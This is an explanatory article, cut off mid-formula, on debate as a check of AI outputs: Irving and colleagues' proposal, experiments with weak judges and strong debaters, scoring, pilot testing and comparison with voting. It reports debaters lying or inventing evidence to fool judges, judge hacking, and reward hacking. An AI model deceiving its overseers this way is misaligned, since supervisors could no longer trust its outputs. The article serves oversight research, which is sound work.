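# Checking AI outputs by debate: competing models, a judge, and the step from factual answers to causal graphs

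## What a debate check is and where the idea came from

A debate check tests an AI model's output. One model produces an answer or other output, a second model examines it and may attack it, and a judge reads both sides and decides whether to accept the output. The judge can be a person or another model, and is often less capable than the debating models. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided. Researchers now also use it to catch ordinary errors, for example in computer code.

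*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives an example from a programming contest. The task is to build a tree (a branching diagram with a single root) that has n nodes and whose subtree sizes add up to a requested number s. A subtree is a node together with everything below it. One model wrote a program that refused a request as impossible only when s was smaller than n. The critic objected that this limit was too low. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other node hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree then has n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one. With three nodes the sum cannot fall below 5, yet the program would accept a request for 3. The judge, a smaller model, rederived the bound, traced a new test case through the code and rejected the program. The rejection was correct, since the program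 passed only 4 of 10 hidden tests. Without a critic, the same judge had traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, and had accepted the program.

### The roles and the comparisons

A debater is any model that argues for or against an output before a judge. In the tree example, the proposer produced the program and defended it, and the critic examined it. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree or disagree with the proposer. Other experimenters give two debaters opposite answers to the same question and have each defend its own.

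To test whether debate helps, experimenters often compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. The judge can usually question the consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this resembles the everyday situation in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a speaker from the team that introduced consultancy described it as a stand-in for training on human feedback, where a person rates a model's answer with no second model to point out its faults.

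Consultancy comes in two versions, and a win for debate means more against one than the other. In the version Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the consultant argues for the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in another. A judge who trusts such a consultant completely will be right half the time, and Kenton and colleagues conceded that this probably makes consultancy easy to beat. Elasky and colleagues therefore used the other version, open consultancy, in which the consultant defends whatever answer it would have chosen anyway.

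The other comparison is direct judgment, in which the judge decides without hearing any argument. It matters more to someone deciding whether to run a debate, because the usual alternative is to let the judge decide alone. Elasky and colleagues use the similar term "direct QA" for asking a model to solve the task from scratch, which mostly measures how hard the task is. Their nearest equivalent to direct judgment is "opening-only consultancy", in which the judge sees only the problem and the proposed answer.

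### Scoring the verdicts

A judge can accept a wrong output (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). Both mistakes occur in Elasky and colleagues' transcripts. In one transcript, a program printed 4 for the input 0, where the correct answer was 1. The critic named that input but misreported what the program would print. The judge replied with a table of checks that listed a special case for 0, which the code did not contain, and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99. In another transcript, the judge invented a bug and rejected a correct program because of it, although the proposer and the critic had both called the code correct.

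False acceptances and false rejections are not always equally harmful. If the verdicts are used to train a model, a false acceptance is worse, because it rewards flawed work, while a false rejection only withholds a deserved reward. For someone who uses debate to filter results, a false rejection may be worse if right answers are rare and hard to replace.

Suppose a judge reviews 100 outputs, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

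| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right (80)** | 76 | 4 false rejections |
| **Output is wrong (20)** | 12 false acceptances | 8 |

The judge reached the correct verdict in 84 cases out of 100. That sounds respectable, but a judge who accepted everything without reading it would get 80. Macro-F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that exposes this. It starts with a separate F1 score for the right outputs and for the wrong ones:

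F1 = 2c / (2c + e)

Here c is the number of outputs of that kind that the judge identified correctly, and e is the total number of mistakes, of both kinds. This gives 152/168, or about 0.90, for the right outputs and 16/32, or 0.50, for the wrong ones. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, about 0.70. The judge who accepts everything scores 0.89 on the right outputs and 0 on the wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.44.

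### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, started from the difficulty of teaching a machine what people want. For some tasks, a person can demonstrate the behaviour. For others, the person cannot perform the task but can recognise a good result, such as a robot doing a backflip. In still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its objection might also be flawed, and so might the reply to that objection. Irving and colleagues proposed having two systems continue this chain of objections until they reached a point that a person could decide.

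In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, two agents see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which swings the judge back, until Bob mentions that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. The debaters follow one line of argument instead of listing every consideration for and against the two places. Irving and colleagues hoped that if both debaters were strong enough, the outcome of that line would be good evidence about all the others. They compared it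 to a Go game between two professionals, where an amateur watching cannot evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end.

The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question whose answer could vary between settings. They offered some support from complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are to solve and to check. If the claim holds, the best strategy for a debater trained to win should be to tell the truth convincingly.

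Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method, in which copies of a model play against each other many times, as game-playing programs do. After training, the model could answer questions without debating. Having two off-the-shelf models argue over a finished output uses the same game for another purpose, and the theory supports this use less strongly. As Kenton, Siegel and colleagues note, the theoretical guarantee of accurate supervision applies only to debaters whose training against the judge has converged. Whether an ordinary debate check works therefore has to be measured.

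### The pixel experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each picture. They trained it on pixels chosen at random from the pen stroke, and it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

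Two players, who could see the whole picture, then chose the pixels. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each announced its digit at the start, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. A player could not lie about a pixel but could pick misleading ones. The classifier then scored the two announced digits, and the player whose digit scored higher won. The honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

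The liar was much easier to catch when it had to commit to one false digit. When Irving and colleagues dropped that rule and counted any wrong guess by the classifier as a win for the liar, the honest player's share of wins fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, though both figures still beat random pixels. The lies that succeeded clustered on a few digits. For instance, it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the restriction to stroke pixels, which prevented an honest player from revealing an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink.

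The experiment's setup favored debate in several ways. The judge chose between two labels, while the unaided classifier had to choose among ten, although the lying player could try all nine false digits and needed only one to work. The players were search programs that could query the judge thousands of times before each move. Most importantly, the players could not present false evidence, whereas in a verbal debate a debater can misquote a source or invent a fact, and the judge has to notice.

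Irving and colleagues raised such worries themselves. People may believe whatever fits their existing opinions, they may lose track of a long argument, and a debater much stronger than its opponent may tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. Later in 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* asked whether the central claim would hold beyond statements that are easy to fact-check. The danger that debaters win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses is now called judge hacking. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe the experimental record since 2018 as mixed. Debate was originally meant for training models, but researchers took much longer to try that at scale. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model this way on mathematics problems,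 with a weaker model as judge.

### Judged debate and group discussion

Everything so far concerns judged debate, in which the debaters address a judge who decides. Many papers also use "debate", or "multi-agent debate", for what is better called group discussion. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave several copies of a language model the same question. Each copy first answered alone, then read the other copies' answers and updated its own. This second step could repeat until the copies agreed. In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, which makes 595 gems. One copy answered 225 and another gave the correct total. After reading the second copy's working, the first corrected its number of rubies to 140 but made a new mistake with the emeralds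 and answered 560. It reached 595 after one more round.

Du and colleagues wanted more accurate answers, and they measured how often the group's final answer was right. A test of judged debate should measure whether the judge can tell right outputs from wrong ones. A group discussion can often reach the right answer and still provide no check, because when everyone in the group agrees on a wrong answer, nobody is left to object.

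The incentives differ too. A copy that drops its answer after seeing a better one is doing what Du and colleagues hoped for, and they found the models rather "agreeable". In the 2018 game, a debater who changes position loses. If Alice had answered the point about Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won, since Bali had already beaten Alaska. The participants in a group discussion are also typically equals, whereas a debate used for supervision has a judge who could not have produced the answer reliably, or at all. A finding that discussion helps three equal models solve arithmetic problems is therefore weak evidence about whether a weak judge can supervise a strong proposer. Conversely, a judge may become better at spotting wrong answers without the proposer's answers improving.

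A method's name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate. In 52.3% of the approaches they catalogued, the participants decided collectively, and in 39.1% a judge decided. Having a judge isn't enough to identify the kind either, because the judge may be as capable as the debaters and may only merge their answers. Readers can check who makes the decision, how that decider's ability compares with the debaters', and whether anyone has a reason to object.

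### Structured outputs and causal graphs

Each example so far ends in a single verdict on a single answer. A structured output, such as a table, a plan or a graph, has linked parts that must also fit together. A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow, or edge, from A to B means that A directly causes B. For example, an arrow from exercise to sleep and another from sleep to mood mean that exercise affects mood through sleep. An extra arrow straight from exercise to mood would mean that exercise also affects mood by some route that bypasses sleep, so evidence that exercise lifts people's mood is not enough to justify it. An arrow from mood back to exercise is plausible on its own, since cheerful people may exercise more, but it forms a loop with the first two arrows, and a causal graph normally may not contain a loop. A judge who approved those three arrows one at a time would therefore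 have approved an invalid graph.

### The steps of a debate check

1. Decide whether a debate is likely to help this judge with this kind of output.
2. Choose the proposer, the critic and the judge.
3. Divide the output into claims small enough for the judge to decide.
4. Set the rules: who speaks when, for how long, and what counts as evidence.
5. Test the judge on outputs whose correctness is already known, and count false acceptances and false rejections separately.
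6. Run the exchange and record the verdict on each claim.
7. If the output has linked parts, put the verdicts together and check that the whole still fits.

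## Deciding whether a debate will help the judge

A debate can help a judge by bringing in evidence the judge hasn't seen, or by pointing out errors in material the judge already has in full. In the early experiments, the judge couldn't see the evidence, and debate eventually did well. Someone checking a program or a graph usually has all the material and needs help finding the mistakes, and debate's results on such tasks are much more mixed.

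### When the judge cannot see the evidence

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) is an early test of debate. It used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Hired writers read each story and argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one in at most 500 characters, with one to three excerpts from the story. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers, with the whole story on screen. They were right on 62 to 70% of questions with the story alone, depending on how the experimenters had picked the wrong option. Their accuracy rose to 72 to 74% when they also had the excerpts, but fell to 68 to 72% when they had the arguments as well. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the respondents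 said they had ignored the arguments because they did not trust them.

Neither side had responded to the other's arguments, so the same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). One question was about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer was to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. Judges now had five minutes for each judgment. They were right 74.8% of the time with excerpts alone and 72.2% with excerpts and both rounds of argument, a difference well within what chance could produce.

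In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge could not read the story. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and the software marked genuine quotations so that the judge could trust them. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small points penalty for each extra round. In 91% of debates, the judge's initial confidence in either answer was between 45 and 55%. Judges finished with the right answer in 84% of debates, after seeing on average only 3.5% of the story.

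In consultancies, with the consultant's side assigned at random, judges were right 74% of the time. The difference from debate was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the judges' mistakes suggest a reason for it. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the decisive passage from a dishonest consultant, and an opponent would have had every reason to quote it.

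Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted little and often repeated its quotations. It was also unconvincing when it defended the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it defended the right one.

Stronger AI debaters brought the advantage back. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had GPT-4-Turbo write sixteen versions of each argument and submit the one that a model rated most persuasive. The judges, some human and some AI, again could not see the story:

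| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Michael and colleagues offered three explanations for why the short debates of 2022 failed. The earlier judges could skim the story themselves, the debaters did not have to keep defending their claims, and the judges could not ask questions. Later results favour the first explanation. Khan and colleagues found that human judges did equally well whether or not they could ask questions, and that AI judges did best after only one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also found that judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two.

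In a further test by Khan and colleagues, AI judges did best when they saw only verified quotations, less well when they saw both quotations and arguments, and worst when they saw only arguments. Excerpts had also helped the crowdworkers of 2022, while arguments had not. Debate in these tests seems to work mainly by showing judges the right passages when they have no other way to see them. This is an inference, because none of these experiments varied only the judge's access to the story.

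The quotations therefore have to be genuine. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence a debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not tell. A judge who can read the source should also read it rather than rely on a debate. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, every judge, including the weakest, did better with the article itself than with a debate about it. A debate over hidden evidence makes sense when the source is too long or too specialised for the judge to use directly.

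### When the judge sees everything

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets of two-choice questions. In three sets, including QuALITY, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five others, the judge and the debaters saw the same text. These five covered school mathematics, formal logic, graduate-level science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. The ninth set added images. In the main experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and four models served as judges.

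On the three sets with a hidden article, debate beat direct judgment for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. On the five text sets with nothing hidden, Gemma 7B did better alone, GPT-3.5 did better with a debate (p = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, did worse with a debate. Kenton and colleagues concluded that Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn from the arguments and that Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 resemble real supervision most closely, and debate helped them slightly or not at all. Cutting the debates from three turns to one made no significant difference.

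Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judges' training was partly responsible. Developers train and test models mostly on answering questions, so the judges may have had little training in weighing two sides of an argument.

Debate can also change the kind of mistakes judges make without changing their average accuracy much. In a further analysis, Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with "open debate", in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and its opponent has to defend the other. On the tasks with nothing hidden, judges were about equally accurate in both. But in open debate they were much more likely to notice when the model had chosen the wrong answer. They were also somewhat more likely to reject its answer when it was right, which is unsurprising because the opponent has to object even to correct answers.

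### Five pairings of debaters and judges

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposed answer instead of requiring it to object. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. The critic first said whether it agreed, and then both debaters spoke for two rounds.

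In each pairing, one model played both debaters and a weaker model from the same family was the judge. The gap in ability between debater and judge varied widely. On the programming problems, the debaters could solve 65 to 74% by themselves and the judges 52 to 65%. On the puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

The table gives the gains in points of macro-F1, where one point is 0.01. The last column gives false acceptances as a share of all verdicts.

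| Debaters and judge | Task | Debate over consultancy (95% interval) | One critique over direct judgment | False acceptances, consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | +18.5 | 16.0% to 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | +17.7 | 18.3% to 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | +14.0 | 27.7% to 18.5% |
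| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | −1.6 | 13.5% to 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | +2.3 | 13.3% to 14.9% |

Debate helped three pairings and made no detectable difference to the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing came partly from the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better in consultancies and the gain shrank to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the safer estimate.

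Most of the improvement over consultancy came from fewer false acceptances, while false rejections changed by less than three percentage points. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge accepted about 61% of the faulty programs after a consultancy and about 33% after a debate, as calculated from the published counts. One puzzle shows how a debate can prevent a false acceptance. The proposed grid was wrong in 165 cells. In the consultancy, the model claimed that the grid consisted of copies and mirror images of the input, and the judge checked only cells that the consultant had checked. In the debate, the critic objected that the input appeared twice, then dropped the point. The judge returned to the objection, tested it against all five examples, and rejected the grid.

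The comparison with direct judgment is less uniform. Opus 4.5 judging alone was too strict, and false rejections made up 21.0% of its verdicts. A single critique from Opus 4.6 cut that to 0.8%, while false acceptances rose from 16.0% to 19.2%. A critic can therefore correct a judge whether it is too strict or too lenient on its own.

Removing the rebuttals did no measurable harm. When the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement, it reached the same verdict as after the full debate on 94 to 99% of items in the three pairings that gained. Simply giving the judge more text did not help either. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues replaced the single consultant with two independent ones, which did not significantly improve results for the larger Qwen pairing and made them worse for the smaller one. These results concern verdicts on finished answers, and rebuttals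 might still be useful when debate is used to train a model.

### Why only some judges gained

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking answers than at producing them, but only three pairings gained from debate, so that advantage alone is not enough. The pairings differed in how much better the critic was than the judge. In the three that gained, the critic's own agree-or-disagree verdicts beat the judge working alone by about 19, 16 and 12 points of macro-F1, calculated from the published error counts. The critic's lead was about 1 point in the smaller Qwen pairing, and the gpt-oss critic was about 6 points worse than its judge.

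A rerun with a better judge supports this explanation. Elasky and colleagues kept the same transcripts but replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model that had played the debaters. The new judge scored 0.80 on its own, compared with 0.66 for the old one. With a debate, both scored about 0.83 or 0.84. Debate's gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the better judge needed less help.

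To see whether judges checked the critic's claims, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the code or rederiving the rule. In the three pairings that gained, the judges did so in 78 to 100% of the reviewed verdicts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82% without a critic but only 16 to 31% with one. For the smaller Qwen judge, the rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. Having a critic seems to have led these two judges to check less. No person has yet checked Claude Opus's labels, but a fall as large as the one for gpt-oss is unlikely to come from labelling errors alone.

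The evidence is stronger for the condition about the critic's lead than for the one about the judge's checking. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment cannot show what happens when only one holds. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score with a critic came within three points of the critic's own score. A careful judge with a good critic would get that result, but so would a judge who simply copied the critic.

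A judge is useful when the critic might be dishonest, or when a particular person or model has to make the final decision. If the critic is trustworthy, its own verdict is about as accurate as the judge's and takes less work to get. Elasky and colleagues did not test dishonest critics.

They also warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The pairings that gained were the most capable ones, so the two conditions may partly be proxies for general ability. The two null results do not rule out a small effect, since the experiment could reliably detect only gains above about three to five points.

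A reader raised a different objection, that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject equally often, even if they are guessing. If half of the outputs are right, a judge who accepts 50% of all outputs at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random gets about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges more willing to accept, so debate might have scored higher on macro-F1 without making judges any better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

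Balanced accuracy does not have this problem. It is the average of two shares, the right outputs that the judge accepts and the wrong outputs that the judge rejects, and every guesser scores 0.50. The published counts give these approximate values for consultancy and debate:

| Debaters and judge | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.75 | 0.89 |
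| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The same three pairings gain and the same two do not, so the objection does not overturn the result. The objection is still a good reason to report both error rates alongside macro-F1.

### A pilot test

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's lead on a small labelled sample before using debate. The sample should consist of real outputs from the proposer that will be used, on the actual task, labelled independently of the judge and the critic. It needs plenty of wrong outputs, because false acceptances can only occur on those. If wrong outputs are rare, the tester can add more and later weight the two error rates by the true proportions of right and wrong outputs.

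The labels themselves need checking. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, debate appeared to raise the rate of false acceptances from 30% to 90%. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tasks and tests, and an automated review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. One task was to produce a series covering a range of dates, including both the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January, the series should have ten days, but the hidden test required nine. Both debaters gave ten and the judge rightly accepted, but this was counted as a false acceptance.

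Sample size limits how small a gain the pilot can detect. With 120 puzzles, the 95% intervals extended about 8 to 10 points on either side of the estimate. If the programming results scale in the usual way, 300 examples would be enough to reliably detect gains of roughly 6 to 9 points, while detecting a gain of 3 to 5 points would take closer to 1,000.

The same judge then reviews every output under three conditions, starting fresh each time:

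1. Direct judgment: the judge sees the task and the output, with any explanation that normally comes with it.
2. One critique: the judge also sees the critic's verdict and reasons.
3. Full debate: the judge also sees the proposer's reply and the later rounds.

The tester can leave out consultancy, since few people choosing a checking procedure would consider it. The tester should also score the critic's own verdicts, which take no extra work to collect.

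The critic's lead over direct judgment roughly predicts how much a critique can add. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, leads of 19, 16 and 12 points came with gains of 18.5, 17.7 and 14.0 points. With the better Qwen judge, the lead was about 5 points and the gain was 4.6. If the lead is close to zero, there is little reason to continue. If the lead is large but the judge does not improve, the tester should read a few dozen verdicts, especially those where the critic was wrong, to see whether the judge is checking the critic's claims.

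No single margin of macro-F1 justifies a debate for everyone, because the two kinds of error have different costs. The added step is worth its price if

(A × cost of a false acceptance) + (R × cost of a false rejection) > extra running cost

where A and R are the numbers of false acceptances and false rejections avoided. Either number is negative if the errors increase. The published error rates and prices imply roughly these effects from adding one critique to direct judgment, for every 1,000 outputs:

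| Debaters and judge | A | R | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 91 | 13 | $5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | −32 | 202 | $330 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | −19 | 5 | $1 |

For the larger Qwen pairing, the critique is clearly worth using. For Opus, it avoids about six false rejections for each false acceptance it adds, so it is worth using unless a false acceptance does more than about six times the harm of a false rejection. The Opus figures come from only about 120 puzzles, so the small rise in false acceptances could be chance. For gpt-oss, the critique makes sense only if a false rejection does at least about four times the harm of a false acceptance.

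The full debate is then worth running only if it beats the single critique by the same calculation. In the three pairings that gained, the debate cost two to four times as much per item as the critique and did not improve the verdicts. A stronger judge is another option to price, although the 122B Qwen judge alone (0.80) scored lower than the 35B judge with one critique (0.85).

The tester should repeat the pilot after changing the judge, the critic or the prompt. When Elasky and colleagues simplified the judge's instructions, the 35B Qwen judge working alone gained 8.5 points of macro-F1, and the gpt-oss judge lost 6.9.

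## Choosing the models, and comparing debate with a vote

Before running a pilot, the tester has to choose the models. Using several is attractive because models make different mistakes, so one may catch what another misses. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a test in which eleven models reviewed 200 mathematical papers with 717 known issues among them. GPT-6 Astra, the most thorough, found every issue in 92 papers. In 115 papers, at least one model found every issue, and together the models found 645 of the 717 issues.

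All eleven models missed 72 of the 717 issues, which shows the limit of combining them. If each model had caught only 40% of the issues, and the misses had been independent (one model's miss made another's no more likely), all eleven would have missed 0.6¹¹, or about 0.4%, of the issues, which is roughly 3. The real misses must have overlapped heavily.

Pooling objections also increases false alarms. If three critics each object to 10% of correct outputs, independently of one another, then 27% of correct outputs will receive at least one objection. Someone then has to decide which objections are sound. A vote avoids that work by ignoring any objection that most of the models do not share.

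### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such models the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with nine, 90.1%.

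If the three models always err on the same questions, the majority is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single model. If they behave like a single model on half the questions and independently on the rest, the majority is right 74.2% of the time.

A majority vote can be less accurate than a single model when each model is wrong more often than right. For example, three independent models that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time. With more than two possible answers, though, the right answer can win with fewer than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that a large enough vote among independent copies of a model is almost certain to be right whenever the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one.

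### Group discussion and its critics

Group discussion adds conversation to the vote. In Du and colleagues' version, which many others build on, copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own for a fixed number of rounds. The group's answer is the most common final answer. Because the procedure ends in a vote, its advantage over a single copy may come from the vote alone. In 2024, Smit and colleagues found that discussion did not reliably beat other ways of combining a model's answers, but their tests focused on medical questions.

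Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran a wider test in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*. They tried five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks, and compared each method with a single model told to reason step by step. No method did significantly better than the single model in more than a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The Multi-Persona method, which is close to a judged debate, never did significantly better.

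Self-consistency, which means taking several answers from one model and choosing the most common, usually did best. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-4o-mini scored 80.7% with step-by-step reasoning, 82.1% with self-consistency and 74.7% with Du and colleagues' method. Part of that gap comes from the prompts, because Du and colleagues' method does not explicitly ask for step-by-step reasoning. It improved when Zhang and colleagues added the request.

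Discussion can also overturn right answers. In one exchange that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, three copies were asked what feeling goes with having fun. Two chose pleasure, the right answer, and one chose laughter, and none gave a reason. After reading one another's answers, all three switched, which made laughter the majority answer.

Choi and colleagues isolated the effect of conversation by counting the votes of five copies before any discussion. These are the average scores on seven benchmarks when every copy could read every other copy's answers:

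| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote scored higher even though it used a third as many model calls as two rounds of discussion. For Qwen, however, the whole gap after two rounds comes from 100 arithmetic questions, on which the vote scored 99% and discussion 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the two methods averaged about the same. Three copies of GPT-4 also did about equally well either way, with differences of at most 1.5 points on four benchmarks. Overall, discussion seems to have added little to the vote and sometimes made results worse.

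Earlier reports that discussion beats the vote may partly reflect how the scoring software extracted the answers. Choi and colleagues used Du and colleagues' extraction rules on school mathematics problems and got 75.3% for discussion and 67.0% for the vote. When they told the copies to write the final answer in a fixed format, discussion scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%.

### Why discussion can leave the average unchanged

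Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model of belief. Each copy's belief is like an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. To answer, the copy draws a ball at random and puts it back. To update its belief, it adds a ball of the matching colour for every answer it hears, including its own.

Suppose five copies each start with 10 balls, 6 of them in the colour of the right answer. Each copy has a 60% chance of answering correctly, so on average three of the five answers are right. Each copy then holds 9 right balls out of 15, which is 60% again. A lucky round with four right answers would raise the figure to 67%, and an unlucky one with two would lower it to 53%, but the luck balances out. In general, a copy with A balls and belief p in the right answer, which hears n answers, has an expected new belief of

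(pA + np) / (A + n) = p

Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale when its expected next value always equals its present value.

The formula requires the answers that a copy receives to be right, on average, as often as its own. That holds when identical copies all receive one another's answers. It can fail when copies receive answers only from their neighbours, because their beliefs drift apart after the first round. It can also fail when the models differ, since a weak model that receives answers from stronger ones should improve. But if all the models receive one another's answers and start with equally many balls, the strong models' losses offset the weak models' gains on average, and the group's overall belief does not change.

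The urn model also gives every answer the same weight, regardless of the reasoning behind it. If sound arguments persuade the copies more often than flawed arguments do, belief will drift towards the truth. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proposes training models to criticise what they read to bring this about. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that giving more weight to confident answers would also work, provided that confidence correlates with being right. That condition may be hard for a critic to meet. In *The Confident Liar* (2026), Keramati, Cheok and colleagues had one model construct an answer and another audit it. The constructor's confidence matched the judged quality of its reasoning about twice as closely as the auditor's did.

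The measurements fit the theory only roughly. Over five rounds, the average accuracy of Choi and colleagues' Qwen copies stayed at 80% on medical questions but fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. On arithmetic, the copies averaged 54% in the first round listed, while the same model scored 81% alone. A neutral process would not lower average accuracy, so something in the logic and arithmetic discussions was doing harm.

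Discussion can make a majority vote less accurate even when it leaves the models' average accuracy unchanged. If three independent models are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If discussion brings them to full agreement and their average accuracy stays at 70%, the majority is right only 70% of the time. This may be one reason the scores in the table fall with each extra round, and it is a reason to record every model's answer before any of them sees another's.

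### When discussion can beat the vote

Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a theoretical result more favourable to debate. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), they proved that discussion can beat the majority vote under certain conditions, one of which is that at least one model starts with the correct answer.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, turn this into an account of gains and losses:

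gain over the vote = H × R + N × I − V × L

- H is the share of questions on which the majority is wrong but at least one model is right, and R is the fraction of these that discussion corrects.
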